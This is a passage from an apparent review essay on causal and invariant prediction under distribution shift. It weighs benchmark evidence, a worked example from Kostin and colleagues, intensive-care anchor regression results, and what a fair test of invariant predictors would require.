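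Machlanski and colleagues point out that a dataset rarely contains every cause of its target, and the recorded causes alone need not form an invariant set. Neither study can rule this out, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their causal inputs may be confounded. The theorem could therefore still hold, but the objection is a weaker defense of the practical advice to use only causes. Anyone who has to predict income from these survey data has the same incomplete list of causes, and using only those causes did not work.

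**Mild shifts.** Kostin and colleagues have an example that shows how large a shift has to be. X1 and X2 are causes of Y, while X3 and X4 are effects:

Y := X1 + X2 + noise,  X3 := Y + noise,  X4 := Y + noise

All noise terms and both causes have variance 1. In the new environment, the means of X1 and X2 and the intercept of X3 all rise by t, and the mechanism of X4 stays the same. The table lists the mean squared errors in the new environment for rules fitted to the old data.

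| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| X1, X2, X4 (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1, X2 (parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 27 |

The stable blanket predicts better than all four inputs only when the shift t exceeds 1.2, and the parents alone do so only when t exceeds 2.4. Pooled learning would therefore do better on a benchmark with shifts of 1, even though every assumption of the theory holds. The bicycle-rental data may be an example, since the model with all inputs did better on average but had the larger worst error.

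On many large benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If models relied on shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the pattern should sometimes break. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is an artefact of the datasets, which do not include the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. On this account, pooled learning wins because its shortcuts still work. This is plausible, but the argument could become circular if a benchmark counted as valid only when pooled learning loses on it. To avoid that, researchers would have to decide which shifts belong in the test before seeing which method wins.

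Averages can also hide failures. Suppose one model is right for 90% of ordinary test images but only 40% of those with an unusual background, while another is right for 85% of both. If 5% of the images have an unusual background, the first model has the higher overall accuracy, 87.5%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches benchmark data for groups of test examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold, and reports finding such groups across widely used benchmarks. A search like this will always turn up some odd subset by chance, so it matters that the examples in these groups share a recognisable theme.

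Much larger gains are possible where a misleading correlation dominates the data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved accuracy over pooled learning by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA (a set of face photographs) and 6.6% on a version of Colored MNIST. The method adapts to the new environment using a small number of unlabelled images, so these figures show how much accuracy pooled learning can lose, not how much an invariant predictor would recover. Most of the other methods in the comparison generalised poorly, and some did worse than pooled learning.

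The best evidence from ordinary data that the size of the shift matters comes from hospitals. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* uses nine databases covering 400,000 patients in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood values. The study reserved three databases for testing because they differed most from the rest, including one from a children's hospital and one restricted to patients with suspected infections. Anchor regression and its tree-based extension improved predictions in new hospitals, especially the most dissimilar ones. The improvements were small on average, though, and anchor regression is a compromise between pooled learning and a strictly invariant method.

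The objection that there are too few environments does not apply to Nastl and Hardt's main comparison, because they chose the causal inputs from outside knowledge, not by comparing environments. It does apply to the learning methods in both studies. In Kostin and colleagues' example, suppose there are two training environments and only the average of X1 differs between them. Every set that contains X1 then looks invariant. ICP returns X1 alone, which gives the worst rule in the table, and IRM returns the pooled rule. Both methods work as designed, but the training data contain no sign that X2 and X3 can shift.

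Researchers usually choose a model's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which may favour models that rely on shortcuts. Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, illustrated the problem with simulated data on breast density. They trained 100 networks with identical settings and tested them on nine altered versions of the data. A network's error on ordinary held-out data was a very poor predictor of its error on the altered data. A score that also measured how well the predictions fitted the known causal graph was a better predictor.

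Nastl and Hardt selected their models by accuracy in the training environments, so they can't exclude this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings in three ways, one of which uses data from the test environment. A method that needed only better tuning should have shown its advantage when settings were chosen with that data. Accuracy on the line also weakens the objection for existing benchmarks, since the usual way of choosing a model works fairly well on such data.

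Another flaw in DomainBed is that its networks were pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that this may leak information about the supposedly unseen environment into a test. The version published in 2024 recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several new environments instead of one.

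### Which mechanisms changed

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if we knew what had changed between the environments. Benchmark studies usually distinguish covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs does not, from concept shift, where the distribution of the outcome given the inputs changes. Nico++, a benchmark with 200,000 images, introduced measures of both. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that these measures showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

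The distinction is useful but too coarse for invariant prediction. If all relevant variables are recorded, there are three cases.

| Mechanism that changes | Y given all inputs | Which inputs do best in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| That of a variable other than Y and its children | Unchanged | All inputs |
| That of a child of Y | Usually changes | All inputs if the change is small, the stable blanket if it is large |
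| That of Y itself | Usually changes | No set is safe in general |

In the first case, pooled learning with all inputs already produces an invariant predictor, so a causal method has nothing to improve. An invariant predictor has an advantage only in the second case. A measure of concept shift does not distinguish the second case from the third, where the causes of Y may be no safer as predictors than its effects. Machlanski and colleagues' reading of the plots has the same limit, because it establishes that relations changed but not which variable's mechanism was responsible.

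Nastl and Hardt's explanation of their results amounts to the first case. They argue that if the environments contain the same combinations of values and differ only in how often each occurs, the best classifier in one environment is the best in all. This is true if the frequencies change only through the inputs, but not if they also change through the target. In the two clinics described earlier, the same combinations of test result and disease occur, but after a positive test the best guess is "ill" in the first and "healthy" in the second. Their explanation may still be right for many of the 16 tasks, but it requires a stable relation between the target and the inputs, which the plots give reason to doubt.

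### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs a system whose mechanisms are known independently of the data. Otherwise a failure can always be blamed on a wrong label or a missing cause. The light tunnel comes closest, because its builders can intervene on one component at a time. Kostin and colleagues used it for such a test, training on three environments and testing on a new intervention. But a lamp and some sensors are very different from a hospital, so success in the tunnel would not show that the assumptions hold in medicine.

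The changes should also vary in strength, so that one can plot each method's error against the size of the shift. The plot would show how large a shift must be before invariant predictors do better, whereas a simple comparison of which method wins depends on the shifts that happen to be in the dataset. The test should also include changes to the target's own mechanism, since invariant prediction is not expected to work under those.

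The input values in the new environment should overlap with those in training. If they don't, a model can fail merely because it has to extrapolate. The result then also depends on the type of model, because outside the range of the training data a linear model continues its line, while a model made of decision trees predicts a constant. Overlap rules out extrapolation as the cause of bad predictions, but it doesn't guarantee good ones, as Zhou and colleagues' two-feature model showed.

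Finally, invariant predictors should be compared with methods that use a few labelled examples from the new environment, which people can often get. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to choose reliably between two fitted rules is inversely proportional to the difference between their errors, apart from a minimum that depends on the number of inputs. In their example, the difference in error between the pooled rule and the stable blanket is about nine times as large at t = 5 as at t = 2. With large shifts, their procedure needed only four labelled examples to select the stable blanket, even when it considered every possible subset of the inputs and used no causal knowledge. With moderate shifts, four examples were too few, and starting from a shorter list of candidates based on the causal graph helped.

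Some existing records come close to a natural version of such a test. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system. A Boston hospital that supplied two of the nine intensive-care databases made such a change in 2008. The new software altered how staff recorded a patient's condition, but presumably not how the condition affected the risk of death. Patients and treatments also change over the years, so the test would have to compare records from shortly before and shortly after the switch.
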